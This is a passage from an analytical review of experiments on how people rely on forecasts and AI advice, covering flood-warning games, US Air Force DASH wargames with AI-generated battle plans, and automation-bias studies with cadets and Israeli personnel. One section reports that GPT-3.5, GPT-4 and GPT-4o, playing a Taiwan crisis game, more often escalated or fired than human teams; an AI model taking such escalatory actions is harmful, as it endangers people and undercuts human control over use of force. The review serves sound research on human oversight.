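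The game had three rounds, and the unit decided twice in each. The first time, players had the information that crisis units normally use. The second time, they also had newer products, such as high-resolution rainfall maps, estimates of who and what a flood would hit, and social media posts. After each round, a moderator explained whether the decision had been a good one.

In most cases, players rated their confidence higher on the second attempt, but in some sessions the advanced forecasts "did not necessarily lead to better decisions", and the choices on the two attempts often looked much the same. This was partly because many groups did well from the start. In the windstorm session, for example, experienced meteorologists recognised the danger in the first round from limited information and briefed everyone else. The students, who knew less, changed their decisions much more when they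 received the new information.

The rise in confidence is also hard to interpret. Players had already discussed the problem once before their second attempt, and a second discussion can make people more confident without any new information. Testing this would require a comparison group that decided twice from the same material.

In the last round of the flood sessions, players did change their decisions when they received a picture, supposedly from social media, of a bridge blocked with wood and debris. Groups that had planned to do nothing set up flood protection and then closed the bridge road. People may well find a photograph of a blocked bridge more convincing than a map of probabilities. But the players knew they were in a game and may have assumed that the designers had included the picture for a reason.

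By 2024, more than 300 people had played versions of the game. Terti, Ruin and colleagues (2024) again report in *Improving decision-making during high-impact hydrometeorological events* that the newer forecasts seemed to make decision-makers more confident. In the discussions afterwards, players also said it was difficult to manage too much data. So people can feel overloaded by information and still feel more confident in their decisions because of it.

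The INSPIRE game tested what people do with different kinds of information. Singhal, Crochemore and colleagues (2025), in *INSPIRE game*, based it on the flood that hit Mumbai in July 2005, though players didn't know this. Each player, working alone as a flood manager, decided whether to take each of four emergency actions in three towns. They did this at noon, before extreme rain, and again at four o'clock, when the river and the tide were adding to the danger. Each time, they decided afresh from three sets of information:

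- rainfall in figures, with the number of people per square kilometre in flood-prone areas
- colour-coded rainfall and exposure, meaning the people and property in the way of a flood
- colour-coded rainfall and vulnerability, which also covers how badly a flood would harm people and how well they could cope

The game involved 72 decisions, each worth 10 points if right and minus 10 if wrong. The 123 players were mainly researchers and postgraduate students at Indian institutions. The correct answers were the choices of an official from Mumbai's city government who also played the game. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that more than one good answer may exist. A low score could therefore mean that a player disagreed with this one official.

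Players were poor judges of what helped them. When asked to pick one set of information, 61 of the 111 players whose answers the researchers analysed chose rainfall with vulnerability. Of those 61, 29% had scored best with it in the first round and 49% in the second. Random choice among the three sets would give about a third. Players' confidence in their own knowledge was not a good guide either. In the second round, players who rated their knowledge lower averaged 197 points and those who rated it higher averaged 179, a difference worth less than one decision.

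Singhal and colleagues blame information overload for the weak first-round results with the vulnerability display. This isn't very convincing, because the display summed up 15 indicators in one colour per town, so players had no more to read than they did with exposure. It also produced the best results in the second round. The display may instead have encouraged stronger action, which was usually wrong at noon and right at four o'clock.

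Scores were higher overall in the second round, and 89 of the 111 players improved. Players may have learned from the first round, but the worsening flood could equally explain the improvement, since taking more actions earned more points in the second round.

In Arnal's game, by contrast, players' ratings of their own decisions matched their results fairly well in both rounds. They rated their decisions after each round, when they could count their remaining tokens, whereas the players in the crisis unit rated decisions they had just made. Seeing their results first may explain the difference, and an official in the middle of a flood can't do that yet.

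### False alarms and missed floods

People who have seen several false alarms may ignore the next warning, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Arnal and colleagues found that players were more forgiving of false alarms than of missed floods. No one whose forecasts ran too high rated them "very bad", and forecasts that ran too low were generally rated worse. Yet when the median is used as the forecast, the sets that ran too high contained four false alarms across the three rivers, while the sets that ran too low contained two misses.

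Arnal and colleagues think this could be because flood damage cost twice as much as protection. But both kinds of mistake wasted 2,000 tokens. A player who ignored a flood paid 4,000 tokens when protection would have cost 2,000, and a player who prepared for a flood that never came paid 2,000 when nothing was needed. Players seem to have reacted to the total amount they paid instead of the amount they could have saved.

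These ratings don't show whether players would have stopped obeying forecasts after more false alarms, because the whole game lasted only 20 to 30 minutes. The INSPIRE game can't show this either. Its "forecast" was the rain that fell in 2005, slightly adjusted, because the best real forecast for the day had predicted 200 to 240 mm and 944 mm fell. Singhal and colleagues also excluded 12 players who took more actions in the safest town than in either of the others. These players had taken almost every action everywhere, so the analysis left out some of the people most inclined to overreact.

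*VigiFlood* (Adam, 2020) is a game for people who live in flood-prone parts of France, and it makes the player responsible for false alarms. The player sees an uncertain rainfall forecast for the next day and chooses a green, yellow, orange or red warning. Simulated residents then decide whether to evacuate, based on the official warning and what they remember of earlier warnings of the same colour. They give the official warning more weight if they trust it. Their trust falls when the rain surprises them, and it falls further after a missed flood than after a false alarm.

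A player can therefore watch the simulated people stop listening after too many orange days. But Adam programmed these reactions based on psychological research, so the game illustrates the cry-wolf effect without providing evidence for it.

To see whether playing the game changes people's attitudes, Adam used an online questionnaire that imitated it and collected 80 responses. Before the exercise, 17.65% of respondents said false alerts made them less vigilant, and another 14.71% said they were never vigilant anyway. The share who said they would always be vigilant rose from 58.82% to 67.65% after the exercise. These percentages fit a group of 34 or 68 people, not 80, so the rise represents only three or six people. Adam describes no comparison group, and respondents answered the same questions twice in one sitting and could fairly easily tell which answer the exercise favoured. Adam recognises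 that people may have given the expected answer or might act differently in a real flood.

Trying the forecaster's job could still help officials who receive AI advice. In the worked example, an official who expects a system with a 90% detection rate to be right nine times out of ten will soon decide that it is broken, while one who knows that two in three of its recommendations will be false alarms has no reason to stop trusting it after two false alarms.

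### Twenty-four storms in a row

The largest of these experiments studied residents receiving warnings. In *Evidence for Overthinking and Poor Decision Making after Mistakes*, Merrill, Koliba and colleagues (2025) recruited 746 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person went through 24 storms in a simulated neighbourhood. In each storm, they received a warning and chose to evacuate or prepare at home. They knew to evacuate for a moderate or major flood and stay for a minor or limited one. After nine seconds, both choices became steadily more expensive. They then learned which choice had been right and how much they had earned, and their winnings were converted to real money.

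The warnings came in six types, each shown once at each of four levels of severity, in random order. Merrill, Koliba and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation-Based Experiments Reveal Differences in the Efficiency of Responses*, had compared the same six with 370 people. They scored each response from 0 to 1, with the highest scores for fast, correct choices:

| Warning | Average score |
|---|---|
| Map of the area expected to flood | 0.783 |
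| The same map with low and high estimates | 0.756 |
| Improved text message | 0.753 |
| Improved text message with uncertainty | 0.729 |
| Standard text alert | 0.709 |
| Warning graphic in current use | 0.648 |

The best and worst warnings were both graphics, so replacing text with a graphic isn't enough on its own. Players scored slightly lower when warnings included uncertainty, but the scoring rewarded speed, and a range takes longer to read than a single estimate. The experiment also didn't study inaccurate forecasts, so players had little use for knowing how far a forecast might be off.

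In the larger experiment, Merrill and colleagues looked at how players did after a costly mistake, defined as the first storm in which a player lost money, typically by staying home in a serious flood. This happened to 614 of the 746 players. They chose correctly 76.2% of the time before the mistake and 68.6% afterwards. After the mistake, they also took about 0.3 seconds longer than expected, given that people generally got faster as the game went on. Merrill and colleagues suggest that some players were overthinking, and that one error can lead to more.

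Much of this fall could come from how the storms were divided. The "before" period ends at a player's first costly missed flood, so it can't include any. A hypothetical player might be right 68.6% of the time throughout, make mistakes equally often in serious and mild floods, and lose money on every serious flood they miss. Without those missed floods, the player would be right in 81% of the remaining storms. Their record would therefore show a bigger fall than the reported one, even though the player hadn't changed.

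The artefact should affect all six types of warning, yet Merrill and colleagues saw no fall in correct choices for standard text alerts. For the graphic in current use, the rate fell from 67.2% to 55.1%, not much better than chance. In the 2024 experiment, players improved with practice on most of the warnings but hardly at all on that graphic, so learning could have hidden the artefact for text alerts and left it visible for the graphic. A fairer test would compare only the mild floods before and after the mistake, since staying home was the right choice in those.

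The published rates also combine needless evacuations with missed floods. People who have just lost money by staying home might start evacuating too readily, which would need a different remedy from misunderstanding the warning.

### What carries over to AI advice

Most of these games gave players forecasts or warnings, and none measured whether people relied appropriately on an AI recommendation to evacuate or open a gate. The windstorm session of ANYCaRE came closest. Finnish civil protection staff, forecasters and electricity company staff used a tool called A4FINN, which combined weather forecasts with estimates of damage. Its map displayed an automatically suggested level of preparedness for the emergency services. Forecasters and civil protection staff said that A4FINN and the impact maps gave them a fuller picture and more confidence. Terti and colleagues didn't measure how often players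 adopted the suggested level, and the session included no deliberately wrong suggestion to test whether anyone would reject it.

The percentages of people who followed a forecast in these games shouldn't be used to predict how many would follow an AI's recommendation. A forecast leaves the official to decide how much risk is too much. Given a 32% chance of a flood, the official can decide whether to evacuate based on how much it would cost the town. A recommendation to evacuate already has somebody's risk threshold built into it, and the official may not know whose. An official can therefore fully believe the system's estimate and still have good reason to reject its advice.

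The value of quick feedback is more likely to carry over. Players in Arnal's game may have detected a biased forecast within five cases because they learned the true river level after each one. An official using the system in the worked example would see it miss a flood about once in 200 situations, and facing that many could take a whole career. An exercise can fit them into an afternoon, but it would have to include the uneventful ones, or players would misjudge how often floods follow a recommendation.

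Confidence is a poor measure of whether an AI adviser helps, and this is probably true outside the games too. Players in the crisis unit became surer of decisions that had barely changed, and INSPIRE players preferred information that often hadn't given them their best scores. An AI that supplies maps, figures and a written argument together could easily have the same effect. An emergency service testing such an AI should record staff's decisions as well as ask whether they found it useful.

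Arnal's game would need only small changes to measure reliance on AI. Players could decide about protection before seeing an AI's advice and again afterwards. The forecasts that run too high or too low would generate the wrong recommendations, and a separate gauge reading would help players spot them.

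## What have wargames shown about commanders using AI-made plans?

In most of the flood games, players received a forecast and decided for themselves how to respond. Since 2025, the US Air Force has used wargames called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) to test software that writes the plan and leaves officers to decide whether to use it. The published results cover the software's speed and the quality of its plans, but not how often officers accepted an unworkable plan or rejected a sound one.

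### Plans in seconds

Most of the participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the Air Force divides command into 52 choices, and each DASH wargame focuses on one. Over two weeks in Las Vegas, programmers from several companies and the Air Force write the software, while battle managers try it in simulated combat and tell the programmers what to fix.

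The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) describes DASH 1, an April 2025 experiment in which American and Canadian personnel worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. The software suggested what participants could do about a particular unit or event, such as striking an enemy target or refuelling friendly aircraft. According to Air Force results reported in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, participants made decisions seven times faster with AI, and the number of valid solutions tripled. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the project, said machine errors were on par with human ones.

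The staff had also had some practice before the AI scenario, because it came second. If the error rate stayed the same while the number of valid solutions tripled, there were also three times as many wrong solutions for someone to catch.

In DASH 2, in July 2025, six company teams and one Air Force team wrote software to recommend the best available weapon for a given target. When an order came in, the software displayed a ranked list, often with reasons, and the battle manager chose from it. One participant, Senior Airman Besner Carranza, told DefenseScoop that the process took about ten minutes without AI and was much faster with it.

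Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that AI made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two companies' systems each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Accuracy was on par with human performance.

Other officials gave different figures for speed. Major General Robert Claude said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates a 400-fold difference per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who by then directed the project, put the gain at sixteenfold. The eight seconds covers only generating the plans, and a commander would want to know how long it takes until someone has checked and approved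 one.

Claude also said some of the plans wouldn't work. His example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* is software that picks a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. This resembles the Hanover recommendation in the pilot experiment, which was sensible except for one missing factor. A battle manager who knew the weather and the weapon could catch the mistake, but someone with less expertise might not.

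Ohlund said that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. If a system with the 70% rate offered 300 options per problem, as the two most prolific systems did, about 90 would be unworkable. Nobody can read 300 options in the middle of a battle, so the battle manager will look at the top few. The important figure is how often those few work, which an average for the whole list doesn't show.

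The scenarios also included ships, satellites and Army missile batteries, which most of the battle managers didn't know well. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said he would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft when a satellite might do the job with less risk, and that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Software like this is most useful when it proposes something an officer wouldn't have thought of, but the officer may then not know enough to judge the proposal.

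### Where the 97% comes from

DASH 3 followed in the autumn of 2025, with American, Canadian and British operators and again seven software teams. The software now wrote whole courses of action, which for a bomber strike might also include refuelling, intelligence and a way to suppress air defences. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the systems produced such plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best system's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans fit that description.

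This compares the best of several systems with what seems to be the overall result for people. Henley's article gives no figure for the other systems. Some of the winner's lead may also be luck, since one of seven equally good systems would usually come out ahead. The Air Force was reporting on its own experiment, and the article doesn't define "viable" or say whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

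Ohlund added several qualifications in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, gave people an hour to solve them and kept them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants had about 20 pages to read beforehand, including tables of weapons data, and forgot or misremembered much of this under pressure. The software had the same documents, but the company behind the best system had first reorganised the data so that its algorithm could use all of it. None of the systems was ready for operational use, and writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

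The 48% figure comes from people solving unfamiliar problems in a hurry, and they would presumably do better on their usual work. But a real war could easily involve the same conditions.

The missing weather data may matter more. In DASH 2, the software had failed to allow for cloud, but the DASH 3 organisers couldn't fully build weather into their simulation, so people introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. It is unclear whether a plan that would have failed in cloud counted against the 97%. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant output, but a plan without them can still fail to account for weather.

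### Overruling a system that is usually right

At face value, the DASH 3 figures mean that an officer who approved every plan from the best system would end up with a workable one 97% of the time, compared with 48% for an officer who ignored the system. The first officer would also accept every bad plan, which is 100% overreliance by the older definition.

Now suppose this officer notices something odd about a plan and could replace it with one of their own, which has a 48% chance of working. Overruling the AI makes sense only if the oddity brings the AI plan's chance of working below 48%. Starting from 97%, this takes a warning sign about 35 times as common in bad plans as in good ones. If only 70% of the system's plans worked, a sign 2.5 times as common would be enough. A vague feeling that something is off therefore doesn't justify overruling the better system, but thick cloud over the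 target of an infrared weapon does. (The calculation assumes that every failed plan does equal harm.)

Officers can also repair a plan instead of replacing it. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some of the output as "80% solutions" that gave the crew a good foundation. Reliance is harder to measure here than in the yes-or-no experiments, because a crew might correct a plan's refuelling but keep the wrong weapon. A researcher would have to compare the AI's draft with the crew's final version, fault by fault.

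Nguyen was sceptical at first and said that working with the software increased her trust in it. Henley writes that trust rose steadily among the operators, but cites participants' remarks and gives no count of the plans they accepted. The growing trust may have been deserved if the software was as good as reported. It would still be useful to know what Nguyen's crew did with the remaining 20%.

That question would be hard to answer with a wargame that used the best system, because a crew given one plan for each of 20 problems would have about a 54% chance of never seeing an unworkable one. The organisers would need to plant errors. With the DASH 2 system, which produced workable plans 70% of the time, the same crew would see about six unworkable plans even if none were planted. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork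 in DASH 2, so the Air Force may already have the data it needs to work out how much the crews relied on the system.

Reports of military trials occasionally mention someone rejecting an AI. The War Zone describes older tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. We don't know whether he was right, so we can't call this underreliance.

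### Longer chains of software in 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force ran a larger version called MASH (the M stands for "Multi"), which linked the three kinds of software from 2025. One program recommended actions against a target, another matched weapons to those actions, and a third built a full course of action around each match. Six company teams and an Air Force team supplied the software. Space Force members took part alongside the battle managers.

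The results so far are mostly about speed. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, as saying that his team could complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken the week before. The team had also gained a week's experience, which may explain some of the improvement. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said analysts were still working on the data. Neither article gives the share of plans that would have worked.

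This share matters more when each system works from the last one's output, because an early error can make every later step wrong. If three programs were each right 90% of the time, and their errors were unrelated, all three would be right only 73% of the time. An officer who sees only the finished plan may find it hard to tell that the first program misread the target.

In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund describes a human "in the loop" as someone who helps to construct the decision. A human "on the loop" makes the final choice after the computer has made and ranked all the recommendations. Ohlund expects officers to move towards being "on the loop". Like a duty officer whose screen opens with a recommendation, an officer in that role may never form an independent view.

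The operators at MASH had instructions to act as expert evaluators. They tried to find weaknesses in the software and reported them to developers sitting behind them. People looking for faults will probably find more than a tired crew using a finished product, so acceptance rates from an event like this could make overreliance look rarer than it would be in service.

The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes another DASH in July 2026, this time with a member of the Space Force leading the crew. According to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, researchers collected data on workload. Elizabeth Frost, who led the event for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that good teamwork between people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources. But a crew's workload can fall either because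 the software does useful work or because the crew has stopped checking it, and telling these apart would require a record of the errors the crew caught and missed.

### Experts and language models in a crisis over Taiwan

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human players with machine players, rather than comparing their plans as the Air Force did. The study divided 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, government, intelligence or academia into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional confrontation between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan.

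The game had two moves. In the first, teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They could recommend letting it fire automatically, using it only to find targets or not using it at all. Lamparth and colleagues randomly told teams that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that its crew was well or poorly trained. In the second move, all teams were told that the president had used the weapon, whatever they had recommended, and that it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. They then had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

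The weapon's stated accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically detectable effect on teams' choices, but China's attitude did. The accuracy result is worrying if it means that experts delegate to a machine without considering how well it works. But they may have had political reasons for their choice that applied regardless of the weapon's accuracy. The experiment could also have missed a real effect. If half the teams heard each description of the accuracy, a rise in support for the weapon from 50% to 75% would not have been statistically significant.

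The weapon did not give advice and no team received an AI recommendation, so the game can't show whether experts would follow one. The game was also designed to have no best action, so nobody could have scored such advice as right or wrong.

The researchers then asked three language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to play the same game. One model wrote the discussion for a whole team of six and chose the team's actions, and each model played 80 games in the main comparison. The models resembled the experts to different degrees:

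| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by human teams, out of 21 | Chance of an aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first one |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | – | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 86% |

Of the three models, GPT-3.5 matched the human teams on the most actions, but it was also the most likely to fire at Chinese vessels. It became more likely to fire when the researchers added the president's priorities, which put American lives first and also included avoiding escalation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than human teams to use the AI weapon for targeting. All three models were more likely than people to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, so they weren't more aggressive in every respect.

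The simulated players resembled humans less in their discussions than in their choices. They made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Instructing the models to have the players discuss their differences didn't help. Describing a whole team as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no statistically significant difference to what the team did.

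Such players are therefore poor substitutes for people in research on reliance. Reliance on AI probably depends heavily on whether a colleague objects and on who receives the advice, as with the battle managers who knew aircraft but not satellites. A simulated staff can't reproduce either influence if nobody disagrees and experience makes no difference. If the same model also generated the advice, the adviser and the staff might agree only because they share the same blind spots.

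The models date from 2023 and 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to write better discussions. Even with more convincing dialogue, researchers would still need data on real officers to show that simulated ones accept and reject the same recommendations. Lamparth and colleagues also cite historical research on early American military attempts to replace human players with computer models, which produced more "rational" play but also more use of nuclear weapons.

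### What a handful of plays can establish

A wargame can generate thousands of plans and still provide little evidence about the people using them. Only a limited number of crews can take part in two weeks, and 6,000 solutions to 20 problems are mainly evidence about the software. If five crews each received one bad plan and all five rejected it, that result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with crews accepting such plans up to 45% of the time.

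Running the game again doesn't fully solve the problem. A crew that has played a scenario knows what is coming, and a different crew brings different experience. In the DASH events, the developers also change the software between runs. If a crew catches more errors in the second week, the reason could be better judgment, familiarity with the scenario or an improved display.

A single play can still show that a mistake is possible. If one experienced crew approved an infrared weapon in cloud, the developers would know that experience doesn't rule out this mistake, and they could fix the display without waiting for statistics. To estimate how common the mistake is, researchers would need to give many crews the same plan and have some of them work without AI for comparison.

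Online wargames are cheaper to repeat. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a Marine Corps competition that will run from December 2026 to April 2027. Service members, government civilians and defence contractors will play against an AI that adapts its courses of action to theirs. Because the AI is an opponent, beating it does not show how well a player would handle its advice.

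After a game, players will be able to discuss it with a language model that uses the game data to point out their strengths and weaknesses and suggest improvements. Some of its explanations may be wrong, and a player who has just lost may be inclined to believe them. If the Marine Corps records which suggestions players adopt and has experts check them against the game data, the tournament could provide evidence about how players rely on AI advice.

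## Do soldiers trust AI targeting advice too much or too little?

The Air Force's published results don't show how often officers accept a bad plan. Other researchers have studied the simpler decision of whether a soldier, cadet or pilot follows advice about a single target. Some of their results contradict a common fear about military AI. But the experiments measured different things, and some didn't record whether people followed wrong advice.

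### Rubber stamps or reluctant officers

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that many legal and ethical scholars expect officers to defer to targeting software until human judgment is little more than a formality. A commentary in Responsible Statecraft makes a stronger claim about Lavender, software that Israel used to list people as targets in Gaza. Citing press reports that approvals took a few seconds, it says the people approving the strikes were "laundering algorithmic decisions with a veneer of authorization". It also argues that nobody can verify enough targets to carry out 1,000 strikes a day.

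The facts about Lavender are in dispute. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite later reporting and conclude that the accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders had decided to accept. An officer who approves doubtful targets under orders isn't showing automation bias, and training that officer to be more sceptical would not change the orders.

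Researchers give several reasons to expect soldiers to rely too much on AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that officers may hand decisions over to it because battles are getting faster, because they know their own limits, or because they don't understand how AI fails. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a concern that soldiers who can blame a machine for a mistake will take less care to avoid it. Dorsey and Bo, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, want regulators to address the risks of software that advises people as well as those of autonomous weapons.

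Research on algorithm aversion suggests the opposite. Shereshevsky argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high, and few decisions carry higher risks than whether to bomb something. He says legal scholars have mostly overlooked this research and repeated the rubber-stamp claim without evidence.

### Friend or enemy?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They could go by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

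In most rounds, participants then received advice from a supposed team member and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right or wrong. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

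Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the rate varied with their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated it at 20% for people with the least background, 25% for people with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Their explanation is that people who know nothing about AI avoid it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot take a balanced view. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

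The rates alone don't establish this, because they don't separate good switches from bad ones. Someone who rarely switches could be discerning or stubborn. An appendix has better evidence, from people who had done badly in practice. Among those with little AI background, about half of the switches that followed AI advice corrected a mistake and the rest introduced one, which is roughly what blind switching would produce. Among those with the most background, nearly 70% of these switches corrected a mistake. But few people can have been at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

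The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. A person who is guessing has no good reason to reject advice from software described as extensively tested, so some of what looks like overreliance was reasonable, given what participants knew. It was also sensible that those who got every practice round right switched after AI advice less often (18% of the time) than those who got none right (over 25%).

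People did not consistently prefer human or AI advisers. They were most likely to change their minds on the advice of a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still being tested, they were more likely to change their minds for the AI than for the human.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

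The study measured overreliance using only the AI advice in the five easier rounds, where the picture showed enough of the aircraft for participants to work out the right answer.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice, when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

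The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all the trials, including those in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The last row comes from a separate analysis of 870 trials in which the AI was wrong, adjusted for age, sex, practice accuracy, AI background and attitudes to AI. The two sets of figures are consistent. If the AI was wrong in half of all the trials, the unadjusted rates of following wrong advice are 18.0% and 7.8%.

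The higher pair of rates is more useful for judging overreliance because it shows how often people who received bad advice were misled by it. The 95% confidence intervals are 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets. Both rates still include people who had already made the AI's mistake before seeing its advice. Leaving them out, as the stricter scoring of reliance does, would raise both rates and probably widen the gap between the groups, because the cadets were more accurate in practice and so probably started with more right answers.

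### Did both groups reject good advice equally often?

Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, about 45%. They conclude that whatever makes cadets less susceptible to bad advice doesn't seem to make them more willing to accept good advice, but there are reasons to doubt this conclusion.

The 45%, like the 9.0%, is a share of all trials. If the AI was right in half of them, people "rejected" about 90% of its correct recommendations. That would be an extraordinary level of underreliance, and the way the paper counts trials may explain it.

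The paper says the analysis kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the trial counts are close to what you would get by including every trial with AI advice. The 702 members of the public each completed five easier rounds, and about 45% of all rounds came with AI advice, which gives roughly 1,580 trials (702 × 5 × 0.45). The analysis contains 1,592. The same calculation gives about 520 trials for the cadets, and the analysis contains 516. Advice that is right or wrong at random will contradict a person's answer about half the time, however good that person is at the task, so keeping only the contradictions should have left about 790 trials for the public and 260 for the cadets.

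The analysis may therefore include trials in which the AI's advice matched the participant's initial answer. The paper defines following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

If first answers were right as often as in practice (77% of the time for cadets and 52% for the public), such agreements would make up most of the cadets' 229 "rejections" but only a little over half of the public's 718. The matching percentages could then hide a difference in how willing the two groups were to accept good advice. The paper's definitions and appendix don't settle the matter, so the figure may be wrong, but this isn't proven. The counts for wrong advice don't have this problem, because people can only switch to advice they had disagreed with.

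### Was it the training?

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching may explain the cadets' advantage. All cadets go through basic military training and take courses such as an introduction to warfighting, and the academy teaches them to work with AI. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove this, and the two groups differed in several other ways:

- West Point had selected the cadets for admission, and 59% of them were studying science or engineering subjects, compared with 36% of the public sample.
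- Cadets were much better at the task before they received any advice. With two possible answers, the public's 52% in practice was close to guessing.
- The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar.
- The cadets were 72% male and all attended one American academy, while the public sample was 43% male and came from nine countries.

The cadets also volunteered, for a little course credit, and just under half of those invited completed the survey. Statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of ability. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. But they also say greater exposure to AI tools explains some of the cadets' higher scores for AI background, and in their theory, AI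 background affects reliance.

After adjusting for which group people belonged to, the analysis found that their AI background did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. This also casts doubt on the idea that learning about AI protected the cadets. Their advantage may come from military training, ability, taking the task more seriously or something else. To find out, researchers would have to vary the training itself, as experiments on practice with faulty systems do.

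Kahn and colleagues see another sign of good judgment in how cadets responded to the adviser's description. Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still being tested. The public barely distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). (The paper's descriptive tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, so the comparison between the rates is safer to use than the rates themselves.)

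Cadets had good reason to believe the description, but it didn't help them judge the advice, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random in both cases. Officers who base their trust on claims about testing will do well if the claims are true, but if a supplier exaggerates, they could be misled more than people who ignore the claims.

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, even though their average score for trust in AI was slightly higher (0.61 compared with 0.59). The groups did differ on one item in the trust questionnaire, which asked whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans. More cadets disagreed than agreed, while in the public sample agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points.

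### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

In the aircraft experiments, people identified a picture. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, studied decisions about whether to strike. Shereshevsky ran the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Before they had results, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* said that personnel might either defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human intelligence because they worry about AI's limits and about who would be accountable.

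According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the team rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system and used the replica in two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but it disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

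Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of these effects, so the reluctance could have been strong or slight. In samples this large, even a modest difference can be statistically significant. If an experiment compared two groups of 500 people and about half of them approved the strike, a gap of just over 6 percentage points would be enough.

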